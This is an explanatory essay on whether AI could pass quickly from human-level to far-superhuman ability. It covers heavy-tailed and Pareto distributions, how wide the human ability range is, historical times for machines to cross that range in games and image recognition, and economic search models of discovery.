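# Heavy-tailed gains in machine intelligence: whether AI could pass quickly from human level to far beyond it

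## What a Pareto-type curve would mean for AI progress

In AI research, *takeoff* is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI far above them, and its speed is how long the transition takes in clock time. Estimates of that time differ enormously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reproduces a 2014 scale by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, on which a takeoff is slow if it lasts decades to centuries, moderate if it lasts months to years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In a slow takeoff, machines would work at about the human level for a generation or more, giving people time to watch and adjust, while in a fast one the machines would pass that level almost immediately.

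One reason to expect a fast takeoff is that gains in machine intelligence may follow a "Pareto-type" curve, on which a few enormous values dwarf all the ordinary ones. The phrase has no fixed technical meaning, and its implications for takeoff depend heavily on what the speaker means by it.

The classic argument for a quick passage does not depend on a Pareto-type curve. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). The modern version starts earlier, with AI systems that automate a large part of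 AI research. On that view, years of progress could take months or weeks, and could happen inside the laboratories before the systems had spread through the economy.

Three years before that paper, Good (1962) argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but that from there "a further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough for a baby Newton. This is a claim that the *human range* (the span on a task between a weak or untrained performer and the best one) is narrow when measured by the cost of building the machine. Its truth doesn't depend on whether machines ever design other machines. Good also allowed for a ceiling on machine intelligence below the level of gifted people, though he thought it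 more likely than not that no such ceiling exists. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### The Pareto distribution

A Pareto distribution is a rule for how often large values occur. Above some minimum m, the share of cases larger than x is

share above x = (m / x)^k

The exponent k is the *tail index*, and the smaller it is, the heavier the tail. With k = 2, doubling x always cuts the share of cases above x to a quarter, whether x goes from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million. The tail of an exponential distribution thins out faster, because each fixed addition to x cuts the share by the same factor. The tail of a normal distribution, the bell curve, thins out faster still.

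The difference is easy to miss at moderate values but becomes very large at high ones. Suppose three quantities all average 2. One follows a Pareto distribution with m = 1 and k = 2, one an exponential distribution, and one a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the exponential, 2.

| Share of cases above | Pareto | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 32,000 |
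| 20 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 9 × 10^18 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 × 10^21 | effectively none |

A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if extremes far above its typical value occur often enough to matter, and *thin-tailed* if the probability of such extremes falls at least exponentially fast. At a value of 10, a few hundred observations would hardly be enough to tell the Pareto from the exponential. The Pareto quantity still reaches 100 once in ten thousand cases, while the other two practically never do.

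According to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the tallest and shortest men on record differ in height by a factor of 4.8, while the largest and smallest American towns differ in population by a factor of at least 150,000. Newman also warns that few real quantities follow the Pareto formula over their whole range, and that some that look as if they should follow it do not. The abundance of North American bird species, for example, spans five orders of magnitude but is probably log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Even wealth, the original case, follows the formula only at the top. The British data in Wagner's *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) fit an exponential up to about £100,000 and a Pareto tail above that.

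The best-known instance is the 80/20 rule, which goes back to Vilfredo Pareto's observation that a fifth of the landowners in Italy owned four-fifths of the land. Not every Pareto distribution has this property. When k is above 1, the richest fraction P of the population holds a fraction P^(1 − 1/k) of the total, so the rule requires

0.8 = 0.2^(1 − 1/k)

Dividing both sides by 0.2 leaves 4 = 5^(1/k), so k = log 5 / log 4, or about 1.16. (*Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives 2.16 for the same rule because it uses the exponent of the density curve, which is always one larger.) The same split applies within the top fifth, so the top 4% hold 64% of the total, and the top 0.8% hold just over half. With k = 2 the top fifth would hold only 45%, and with k = 3 about a third. At k = 1 or below, the theoretical average is infinite, and the total depends on how large the largest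 case happens to be.

### A distribution, a returns curve and a path in time

The formula has no term for effort or time, yet people use the word "Pareto" for a distribution (how values spread over cases), a returns curve (what more effort yields) and a path in time (how fast capability rises by the calendar). These uses are easy to confuse, partly because all three can take the form of a power law. Newman points out that Newton's inverse-square law of gravity is also a power law but is not a distribution.

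A plot of a Pareto distribution can also look like a plot of explosive growth. When the cases are plotted from smallest to largest, the curve is nearly flat for most of its width and then rises steeply at the right-hand edge. Its height at rank u, where u runs from 0 to 1, is m / (1 − u)^(1/k). In one of the growth paths that Ord tabulates, capability rises as 1 / (t* − t), growing without limit as t approaches some future date t*. With k = 1, the two curves have exactly the same shape. But the horizontal axis is rank in one and time in the other, so the Pareto curve does not predict how capability will change over time.

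To get from a distribution to a speed, we also need a rule for what effort achieves and a rule for how effort changes over time. As a toy case, suppose research is a series of random draws from a Pareto distribution of ideas with m = 1 and k = 2, and only the best idea so far counts. After n draws, the best is roughly n^(1/k), which here is the square root of n, so it is about 10 after 100 draws and about 100 after 10,000. This estimate, which Newman also gives, is the value that one draw in n should exceed. The resulting returns curve is discouraging, because each tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many draws.

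Now add time:

- If researchers make 100 draws a year, the best idea stands at about 10 after one year, 20 after four years and 100 only after a century.
- If the total number of draws doubles every year, the best idea improves by 41% a year indefinitely, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If better ideas speed up research, and the rate of drawing rises in proportion to the best idea so far, the best idea improves along a straight line.
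- If the rate of drawing rises with the *cube* of the best idea, the model runs off to infinity by a finite date.

A heavy tail with an index of 2 is compatible with very slow progress, steady growth or an explosion, depending on the assumptions about effort.

In a more careful model, one also could not tell from a tail index alone whether to expect an explosion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models ideas of random size that arrive one after another, each raising the rate at which the next arrives. For any distribution of positive idea sizes, runaway growth is practically certain if the returns to research are above a threshold, and impossible otherwise. The distribution does affect when the explosion comes. For one heavy-tailed family, for example, the date follows a gamma distribution.

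In its everyday sense, the 80/20 rule describes diminishing returns, so it is a reason to doubt that AI would shoot past human level. When people apply the rule to a project, they usually mean that the first fifth of the effort brings four-fifths of the result and the remaining effort brings the last fifth. On those figures, a unit of effort in the later stretch yields a sixteenth of what it yielded in the early one. An AI project that behaved this way would come close to human performance quickly and then make slow progress on the rest.

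However, effort yields less and less here only if somebody picks the best opportunities first. Researchers often cannot tell in advance which ideas will bring large gains, and then those ideas can turn up at any point in the sequence. Progress under those conditions is *lumpy*, meaning that a few big advances supply much of the total. Lumpy progress could carry AI past the human level in a single jump if a big advance happened at the right moment, but it need not accelerate. If the gains simply add up and k is above 1, the thousandth draw is worth as much on average as the first.

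### Where a heavy tail might sit

The heavy tail in arguments about takeoff may be in the size of ideas, in human ability, or in the length of research tasks. Evidence that one of these is heavy-tailed is not evidence that the others are.

If idea sizes have a heavy tail, a handful of discoveries would matter more than thousands of routine ones. AI systems that multiplied the number of attempts could then find much bigger ideas, because the biggest idea found keeps growing substantially with more attempts, whereas with a thin tail it would hardly grow. This effect tends to hasten takeoff.

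The tail of the distribution of human ability determines how far a machine must improve to get from the typical human level to the best. If the best mathematicians or programmers outdo typical ones by orders of magnitude, a machine at the typical level may still have a long way to go. If people bunch closely together, as Good's remark about the baby Newton suggests, a machine that reaches the average soon passes the best. The distribution doesn't show how quickly a machine would move through the human range, or what lies beyond the best human.

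Long research tasks have the opposite effect from big ideas. If most AI research tasks take a person hours or days but a few take months or years, and AI systems master the short ones first, the long ones stay with people and may hold back everything that depends on them. For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the pace of research depend partly on how fast the share of human-only tasks shrinks. A heavier tail of task lengths means more work that AI can't do for longer, and so a later takeoff. The claim that intelligence is heavy-tailed could therefore support either side of the debate, depending on which quantity has the heavy tail.

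### The problem of scale

IQ scores follow a bell curve because test makers convert the raw results to fit one, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The shape of the curve therefore cannot show that the underlying ability is thin-tailed. The test also does not establish that a person who scores 130 is 30% more intelligent than a person who scores 100.

Whether a quantity is heavy-tailed can depend on the scale used to measure it, as earthquakes show. The Richter magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the greatest amplitude of the ground's motion. Newman lists the amplitude of Californian earthquakes among the quantities that appear to follow a power law. The logarithm of a Pareto quantity, counted from its minimum, is exponentially distributed, so the same earthquakes are heavy-tailed in amplitude and thin-tailed in magnitude. A builder who wants to know how far the ground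 will move has good reason to prefer amplitude, but it is much harder to give such a reason for preferring one scale of intelligence. A tester might count correct answers, an employer might measure the value of the work, and a historian of science might count major discoveries, and these measures could be distributed quite differently across people.

The choice of scale also affects how fast progress appears to be. Chess ratings on the Elo scale are logarithms of playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its Elo rating rises linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold over the same period. Ord observes that some papers single out chess as a field where AI improves only linearly, and that "exponentially" would describe the same record equally well.

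Reliability gives a starker example. Suppose a system's success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. The second gain is a tenth of the first in percentage points, but the average number of tasks per failure grows tenfold each time, from 10 to 100 to 1,000. At a 100% success rate that number becomes infinite, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord thinks a similar caution applies to the *time horizon*, a widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a task, timed by how long skilled humans take, a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sorts of task in the test, which a system could achieve while lacking creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

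Some claims about AI progress hold whatever unit is used. Ord points out that if a measure goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does so by the same date, although growth can be faster than exponential on one and not on the other. Rankings also stay the same. The dates on which a program first beats an average club player and first beats the world champion are the same in Elo points and in odds, and so is the interval between them. Researchers can therefore measure the time from average to best human performance on a given task without first settling what a unit of intelligence is. How far a program is above human level does depend on the unit, so anyone who predicts a leap far above that level has to name the measure on which it would be one.

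## How wide the human range is, and how fast machines have crossed it

The best-known argument that the human range is narrow comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky observed that people deal only with other people, so to them intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a longer scale, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, and which continues far to the right, towards minds unlike any human's.

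His reason was that all human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to that design. A chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. The distance from the village idiot to Einstein is therefore "tiny, in the space of brain designs". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and disagreed, because he thought Einstein belonged far to the right.

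Yudkowsky did not say in the essay how fast AI would improve. His diagram implies a fast takeoff only if the work of improving an AI is roughly proportional to the distance in brain design. In that case, an AI that had taken decades to get from mouse to village idiot would need very little time to reach Einstein, and people would have almost no warning.

That extra premise is doubtful. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives a counterexample. Brain-dead people often have much the same cognitive architecture as living people, but it doesn't follow that an AI at the level of a dead brain would be easy to raise to the level of a living one. Small differences in design can make large differences in performance, and the right small change can be hard to find. AI developers also don't start from a human brain, so the differences that set Einstein's brain apart may have no counterpart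 in their machines.

### How much people differ

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI development, thinks the human range is large compared with the space below it. On most tasks, some people have no ability at all. That alone is weak evidence, since someone in a coma can't do any task, but the gap between ordinary and excellent performers is also wide. In 1957 William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were the most numerous. Programmers may differ by a similar factor, though this is disputed. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these people were probably above average, so the range across the whole population should be wider.

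AI Impacts also compares brains with bodies. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, although they all have nearly the same anatomy. People with similarly built brains might vary as much in mental ability.

Some of the variation has little to do with intelligence. A typical adult might fail every Putnam problem because they lack training, and a scientist may be more productive because they work longer hours. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the difference comes from general ability and how much from learning or other traits.

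The width of the human range also depends on the task. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites research on expertise which found that experienced practitioners are hardly better than novices in fields where they get little feedback on their judgements. One 15-year project found that highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attributed this to history being too complex to forecast that far ahead. On such a task the human range is narrow, and a machine might not get far above it.

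AI Impacts leaves open how far it is possible to surpass the best humans in general. Prediction has limits, but that does not imply that people are close to them.

Even a wide human range wouldn't show how hard it is to build something smarter than a person. New harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. If many of them affect the brain, people will differ noticeably in ability, no matter how hard it is to improve on the best brains. AI Impacts compares this to a machine, which often gets worse when a random piece is broken but doesn't get better when a random piece is added. Human variation is therefore weaker evidence about AI progress, in either direction.

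### Why output is more skewed than test scores

Counts of what people produce look very different from the bell curve of IQ scores. In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) found that individual performance did not follow the normal distribution that their field usually assumes. Their five studies used 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Personnel Psychology, which published the paper, called the pattern Paretian when it named the paper its best article of the year.

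*A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* reviews data in which countable output in science, sport, literature, music and politics is also strongly skewed and spans orders of magnitude. Power laws fit the data well, but so do stretched exponentials, whose tails eventually thin out faster than a power law's.

The main objection is that the extreme skew may come from the performance measures that O'Boyle and Aguinis used, as Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) suspected in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*. They listed seven conditions that a measure must meet before it can support conclusions about the shape of the distribution, including that it reflect people's behaviour. A count of seats won could fail that condition. A candidate with 51% of the vote wins the seat and a rival with 49% wins nothing, so the count makes two similar campaigns look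 completely different.

Even if the counts are accurate and output really is this skewed, ability need not be. Suppose a person's output is the product of ten independent skills, and on each skill half of all people score 1 and the other half score 2. Nobody is more than twice as good as anybody else at any one skill. A test that gives one point per strong skill would produce a symmetrical, roughly bell-shaped distribution of scores centred on 5, while output would be 2 raised to the power of that score.

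| Strong skills out of ten | People per 1,024 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 120 | 8 |
| 5 | 252 | 32 |
| 7 | 120 | 128 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 |

The top person produces 32 times as much as the median person, and the 17% of people with seven or more strong skills account for 56% of total output. Test scores and output have differently shaped distributions across the same people because the effects of skills are added in the test score but multiplied in output.

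When output is the product of many small factors, its distribution is close to log-normal, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Over a limited range of values, a log-normal can be hard to tell from a Pareto. Output can also become skewed in other ways, for example if early success brings a scientist more money and better colleagues. The shape of the curve doesn't show which mechanism produced it, as *A Dynamic Network Model to Explain the Development of Excellent Human Performance* also cautions.

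In the toy model, a machine that doubled every skill from 1 to 2 would go from the worst human output to the best, a factor of about a thousand. So the human range can be wide in output even when the skills behind it vary little. Yudkowsky and AI Impacts could both be right, but about different quantities.

A forum essay, *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, builds on this possibility. In 1905, Einstein proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. His brain presumably differed little from those of other good physicists, but he achieved far more. The essay concludes that an AI near Einstein's level might gain a great deal from small changes, even if it played no part in improving itself.

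Some readers replied that scientific credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. A physicist slightly ahead of everyone else can make a string of discoveries that others would have made soon afterwards, so the gap in output exaggerates the gap in ability. This explanation fits light quanta less well, because most physicists rejected them for years after Einstein proposed them. Another reply was that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, which left room for an unusual brain to stand out. Developers already train AI systems for abstract reasoning, so a small adjustment may have less room to improve them. Einstein is also a single example, and people pick him because he is extreme.

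### How long machines took

Past cases of machines crossing the human range are more direct evidence. In 2020 AI Impacts tried to find, for several tasks, the year a machine first matched a weak human performer and the year one first surpassed the best.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the time from when machines reached an Elo rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, to when the highest machine rating passed the highest human one. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) uses a similar pair of milestones. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies on results against human players, since draughts has no such ratings in this record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers image recognition, which few people practise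 as a skill. The task is to name the object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. The "weak" human is the median of five untrained people, and the "best" is the better of two annotators who had studied the categories.

| Task | Weak human | Best human | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, Elo 800 | Garry Kasparov, Elo 2851 | 1957–2006 | about 49 |
| Go | Beginner | Ke Jie, ranked first in the world | before 1987–2017 | over 30 |
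| Draughts | Beginner | World champion Marion Tinsley | about 1956–1994 | about 38 |
| Image recognition | 19% error | 5.1% error | 2012–2015 | 3 |

The video game StarCraft took about 21 years, from 1998 to 2018, by the estimate of Korzekwa (2020), also at AI Impacts.

These dates are less certain than they look. The early chess rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The draughts program of 1956 counts as a beginner partly because IBM demonstrated it to shareholders and reportedly saw its share price rise. At the other end, the program Chinook drew six games with Tinsley in their 1994 match and won none before he withdrew with cancer. The length of a crossing also depends on the endpoint chosen. If the chess crossing ended with Deep Blue's match victory over Kasparov in 1997, it took 40 years.

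The three-year figure for image recognition is the least comparable. Its human range comes from only five volunteers, who scored between 74% and 89%. Nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of practice, because nobody has had a reason to try. Machines would have taken longer to cross a range from a weaker novice to a true champion, but even several times three years would have been quick compared with chess.

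Chess programs improved at about the same rate while crossing the human range as they did afterwards. The best program's Elo rating rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year, and then to 3558 in 2020, or about 47 points a year. The ratings come from different lists, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign that progress stalled or took off at human level.

How sudden progress in Go looks depends on the starting point. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone advantage. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to champion, and the last part of that, from below professional level to champion, took about six months.

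The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, is a more recent example. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later two systems built on large language models, one from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI, reached the gold-medal standard working from the ordinary text of the problems and within the contest's time limit. Because the conditions were stricter, the step from silver to gold understates the progress. The contest sets new problems every year, so systems are less likely to have memorised the answers, but the difficulty also varies from year to year.

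Olympiad contestants are among the best young mathematicians in their countries, and only about one in twelve wins gold. Most adults would score close to zero, so there is no obvious year in which a machine first matched a weak human. The 2025 systems solved five of the six problems, which put them level with gold medallists but behind the contestants who solved all six. The result therefore shows when machines passed through part of the upper human range, but it doesn't measure the time from average to best.

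In 2025 Yudkowsky accepted that he had underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that the transition had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or under about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot level only with OpenAI's 2024 models. Both remarks can be true, because a few years is short compared with the decades before it but far longer than a prediction of days or weeks would allow.

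### Why some crossings are slow and others fast

A crossing time is the width of the human range divided by the speed of progress, so a slow crossing can mean a wide range or slow progress. In chess, the speed of progress depended heavily on computing power. Each extra move of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions a program has to examine, so exponential growth in computing power produced a fairly steady increase in depth, and therefore in rating. In Go, AlphaGo learned which lines of play to ignore, and it improved abruptly. Image recognition also improved abruptly when researchers switched to deep neural networks in 2012. In both cases progress sped up while the width of the human range stayed the same.

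There are several possible explanations for why the human range is so wide. Harmful mutations, for example, could explain why people with nearly identical brain designs differ so much. But they don't explain why those differences would be large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse, as the cases where machines crossed the human range slowly seem to suggest.

The human range may be widest on tasks for which evolution never prepared the brain. People catch a ball effortlessly despite the hard calculation involved, but most cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Chess may be more like multiplication. A weak player would then be using very little of the brain's capacity, while a master has learned to see a position almost as directly as a face. This would explain why the human range is wide in chess and narrow in recognising objects, and so why machines took 49 years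 to cross the first and three to cross the second. Driving fits this explanation badly, because it relies on vision and movement, which are old abilities, yet self-driving cars spent years between the level of the worst human drivers and that of the best.

Another possible explanation is that many tasks, such as driving, combine different abilities. A self-driving car could be far better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, and far worse at coping with ice or an animal on the road. Its overall record would fall within the human range even if it had crossed that range quickly on each ability. This was also true of chess to some extent. For years after Deep Blue's victory, people could still find strategies that confused computers, and a human and a computer together could beat either alone. If this explanation is right, machines should cross the human range more slowly on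 tasks that mix many abilities than on tasks that test only one.

It is also possible that people are much further above other animals than Yudkowsky's diagram implies. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far above the chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range. An AI project that started from zero and gained four points a year would match a chimpanzee after five years, but would take more than 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein.

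A wide human range is reassuring only if progress stays steady. Evolution got from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to Einstein in a short time by evolutionary standards, without redesigning the brain from scratch. If that step was enormous, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works, and AI developers might find the same shortcut. AI could then cross even a wide human range quickly.

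A more specific possible explanation for large language models is the supply of training text. Developers train these models to predict text that people wrote, and ordinary human text is plentiful, so a model might quickly reach roughly ordinary human performance. Text that records how the best thinkers work is much scarcer, so progress could then slow down, however far apart ordinary and brilliant minds are. If this were the main factor, we would expect a visible bend in the record at about the human level. Instead, measured time horizons rose smoothly through the period when developers began to rely less on imitation. The explanation may still hold for abilities that are harder to measure.

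The record also probably contains fewer fast crossings than a fair sample of mental tasks would, and some may have happened too early or too quickly for anyone to record. People stage contests between humans and machines on tasks where both have a chance of winning. The two are more likely to be closely matched at any given time if the human range on the task is wide, so well-documented crossings will tend to be slow. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its cases are board games and that it had not looked into arithmetic or poker.

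### From one benchmark to general ability

A fast crossing on one test is weak evidence for a fast crossing in general. Suppose a job draws on ten skills, and AI takes three years to cross the human range on each. If AI enters the range on all ten in the same year, it crosses the range for the whole job in three years. If it enters the range on one new skill every three years, crossing the range for the whole job takes thirty years. A benchmark for any single skill would show the same three-year crossing in both cases, because it doesn't measure how far apart the starting dates are.

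The outcome also depends on whether strengths make up for weaknesses. When skills multiply, as in the toy model of output, a machine that is four times as good as a person at one skill can be a quarter as good at another and still match the person's output. In other jobs the weakest skill sets the limit, so a self-driving car's quick reflexes don't help if it doesn't recognise ice. Language models seem to have uneven skills, with far more knowledge than any person but less ability to learn from a few examples. They can look brilliant on tests that reward knowledge and poor on others. Averaging those results would put them somewhere in the human range but wouldn't describe what they can do.

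Many tasks lack a suitable human baseline. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to compare machines with people in five areas, including poker and image classification, and ran into this problem. Some programs had been compared only with experts, so there was no way to tell when they passed beginners or average performers. In other areas, machines and people made different kinds of mistakes, not just different numbers of them. The project turned to describing those differences instead of measuring them.

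The olympiad result shows that AI can solve hard, well-defined problems that a gifted student could solve in a few hours. Choosing a worthwhile problem and keeping a project going for months take other skills, which the olympiad doesn't test.

One good reason to expect general crossings to be faster than the board games suggest is that developers now train one model on many subjects at once. An improved training method can raise the model's performance in several subjects together, whereas progress in chess programs did nothing for Go because each program played a single game. Crossings in different skills would then start closer together. A few skills that improve slowly could still delay the general crossing, so a fast crossing on one benchmark is stronger evidence of a fast general crossing when tests of quite different skills show crossings at about the same time.

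AI Impacts also cautions that its figures come from a period when people improved the machines, and that the figures would be a less reliable guide to a future in which AI systems improved themselves.

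## What the spread of idea sizes does to the pace of discovery

The machines in the previous section improved because people found better ways to build them. Economists often model this search as random draws of ideas in which only the best so far counts, much like the toy case in the first section. The pace of progress then depends on how fast researchers draw ideas and how heavy the tail of idea sizes is.

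In the toy case, which used a Pareto distribution starting at 1, the best of n draws was roughly n^(1/k), the value that one draw in n exceeds. For an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the same estimate gives the natural logarithm of n. The table compares these with a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations above the average, and with a log-normal distribution whose logarithm follows that normal distribution.

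| Distribution of idea sizes | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1 million | Best of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, k = 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Log-normal | 22 | 116 | 400 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.75 | 6.0 |

Going from a thousand draws to a million makes the best idea 32 times as large under the Pareto distribution, twice as large under the exponential, and about one and a half times as large under the normal. Going from a million to a billion multiplies it by 32 again under the Pareto, but by only 1.5 under the exponential and 1.3 under the normal. A thousandfold increase in effort therefore always brings the same proportional improvement under the Pareto, but a shrinking one under the thin-tailed distributions.

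The tail index, k, also makes a large difference. The same thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the size of the best idea by 1,000 if k is 1 but by only 10 if k is 3. Predicting what extra research will achieve therefore depends on knowing the value of k, not only that idea sizes follow a Pareto distribution.

### Records are equally rare under every distribution

The economist Charles Jones proved a theorem that explains these patterns. Let Z be the best of n draws, and let S(x) be the share of the distribution above x. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that for any continuous distribution, as n grows,

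probability that n × S(Z) is at least y → e^(−y)

As the number of draws, n, grows, the distribution of n times the share of ideas better than the current best approaches an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. That share is therefore about 1/n, though it varies with luck.

The proof scores each idea by the share of the distribution above it, so a median idea scores 0.5 and an idea at the edge of the top 1% scores 0.01. These scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution. The best idea has the lowest score, which is at least y/n exactly when all n scores are. This happens with probability (1 − y/n)^n, which approaches e^(−y) as n grows.

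Jones compares the result to temperature records. If the climate is stable and we have n days of readings from Palo Alto, the chance that the next day sets a new record is roughly 1/n. The same holds for ideas, so the shape of the tail doesn't affect how often researchers beat their previous best. Between the thousandth draw and the millionth, they can expect about seven new records under any of the distributions in the table.

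The tail does affect the size of each record. Under the exponential distribution, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, so seven records take the best idea from about 7 to about 14. Under the Pareto distribution with k = 2, each record multiplies the size of the best idea by about 1.65 (a geometric average), so seven records multiply it by a little over 30.

A heavy tail also makes progress less predictable. After a thousand draws from the exponential distribution, the size of the best idea has a 90% chance of falling between about 5.8 and 9.9. For the Pareto distribution, the range is about 18 to 140. With more draws, the exponential range narrows relative to the size of the best idea, while the Pareto range does not. If the tail is heavy, two research communities that work equally hard could make very different amounts of progress by chance.

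### How a Pareto tail gives steady growth

Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) uses a search model to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. If each researcher produced a steady stream of equally valuable ideas, growth should have sped up.

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of the model, assumes that researchers look for better ways to produce particular goods. An idea earns a patent only if it beats the best existing technique for that good. The best technique improves with each patent, while the distribution of undiscovered techniques stays the same. After n draws from it, the next has about a 1/n chance of success, so researchers need a growing number of draws to keep the flow of patents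 constant.

This explains the flat patent record. For productivity to also keep growing at a constant rate, the average patent must improve on the previous technique by a constant percentage. A Pareto tail makes this possible because it has the same shape at every scale. With a thinner tail, the typical percentage improvement would shrink as technology advanced.

The result is a simple rule for long-run growth:

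growth rate of productivity = growth rate of cumulative draws / k

The same expansion of research raises productivity faster when the tail is heavier, which means a smaller k. For example, a sixfold rise over forty years is about 4.6% a year. If cumulative draws grow at that rate, productivity grows by about 2.3% a year when k is 2 and by about 1.1% when k is 4.

Exponential growth in the model needs both a Pareto tail and exponentially growing research. If the number of researchers stays constant, the total number of draws grows linearly. After a century of constant effort, one more year adds 1% to the total, so under the rule with k = 2, productivity rises by only half a percent that year. In Kortum's economy, population growth supplies the extra researchers, and larger markets make patents valuable enough to justify the rising cost of finding them.

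Kortum's assumption that the distribution stays fixed may not hold, because discoveries can make new kinds of discovery possible. The 1997 version of *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* allows past research to improve the distribution that researchers draw from. Kortum argues that this effect cannot have been too strong, or patents per researcher would not have fallen. This inference is about the American economy as a whole, and a young field such as deep learning might differ.

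### Exponential growth from thin tails

For some time, economists took Kortum's result to mean that steady growth in such models requires a Pareto tail. Jones shared this view when he wrote *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2004). The requirement seemed awkward because nobody had a good independent reason to think that ideas follow a Pareto distribution. In many other cases, such as city sizes, economists derive the Pareto pattern from growth instead of assuming it.

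In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones avoided the requirement by treating ideas as recipes that combine ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or out of it, so N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, twenty about a million, and thirty about a billion.

The columns of the table above correspond to ten, twenty and thirty ingredients. With the exponential distribution, the best recipe is worth about 6.9, 13.8 and 20.7 respectively, so each extra ingredient adds about 0.69. If the number of ingredients doubles every twenty years, so does the value of the best recipe. Progress is then exponential even though the tail is thin, because the number of possible recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients.

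Jones works out how the best idea grows under several distributions of idea size. Two patterns of research are especially useful to compare. In one, the number of draws grows exponentially; in the other, the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so the number of draws grows combinatorially.

| Distribution of idea sizes | Best idea if draws grow exponentially | Best idea if ingredients grow exponentially |
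|---|---|---|
| Normal | rises as the square root of time | grows exponentially |
| Exponential | rises in a straight line | grows exponentially |
| Log-normal | grows at a falling percentage rate | grows faster than exponentially |
| Pareto | grows exponentially | grows faster than exponentially |

A Pareto tail is therefore enough for steady growth when the number of draws grows exponentially, but growth in general doesn't require one. With combinatorial search, a Pareto tail would produce an explosion, although in this model the best idea would still be finite at every date. Some tails, such as that of the Gompertz distribution demographers use for lifespans, are so thin that even combinatorial search gives only linear progress.

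Jones also found the case that Kortum had missed, in which a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth. It requires a tail so heavy that the *logarithm* of an idea's size follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 1. Jones treats this case as a mathematical illustration because such a heavy tail would make firms far more unequal in size than they are.

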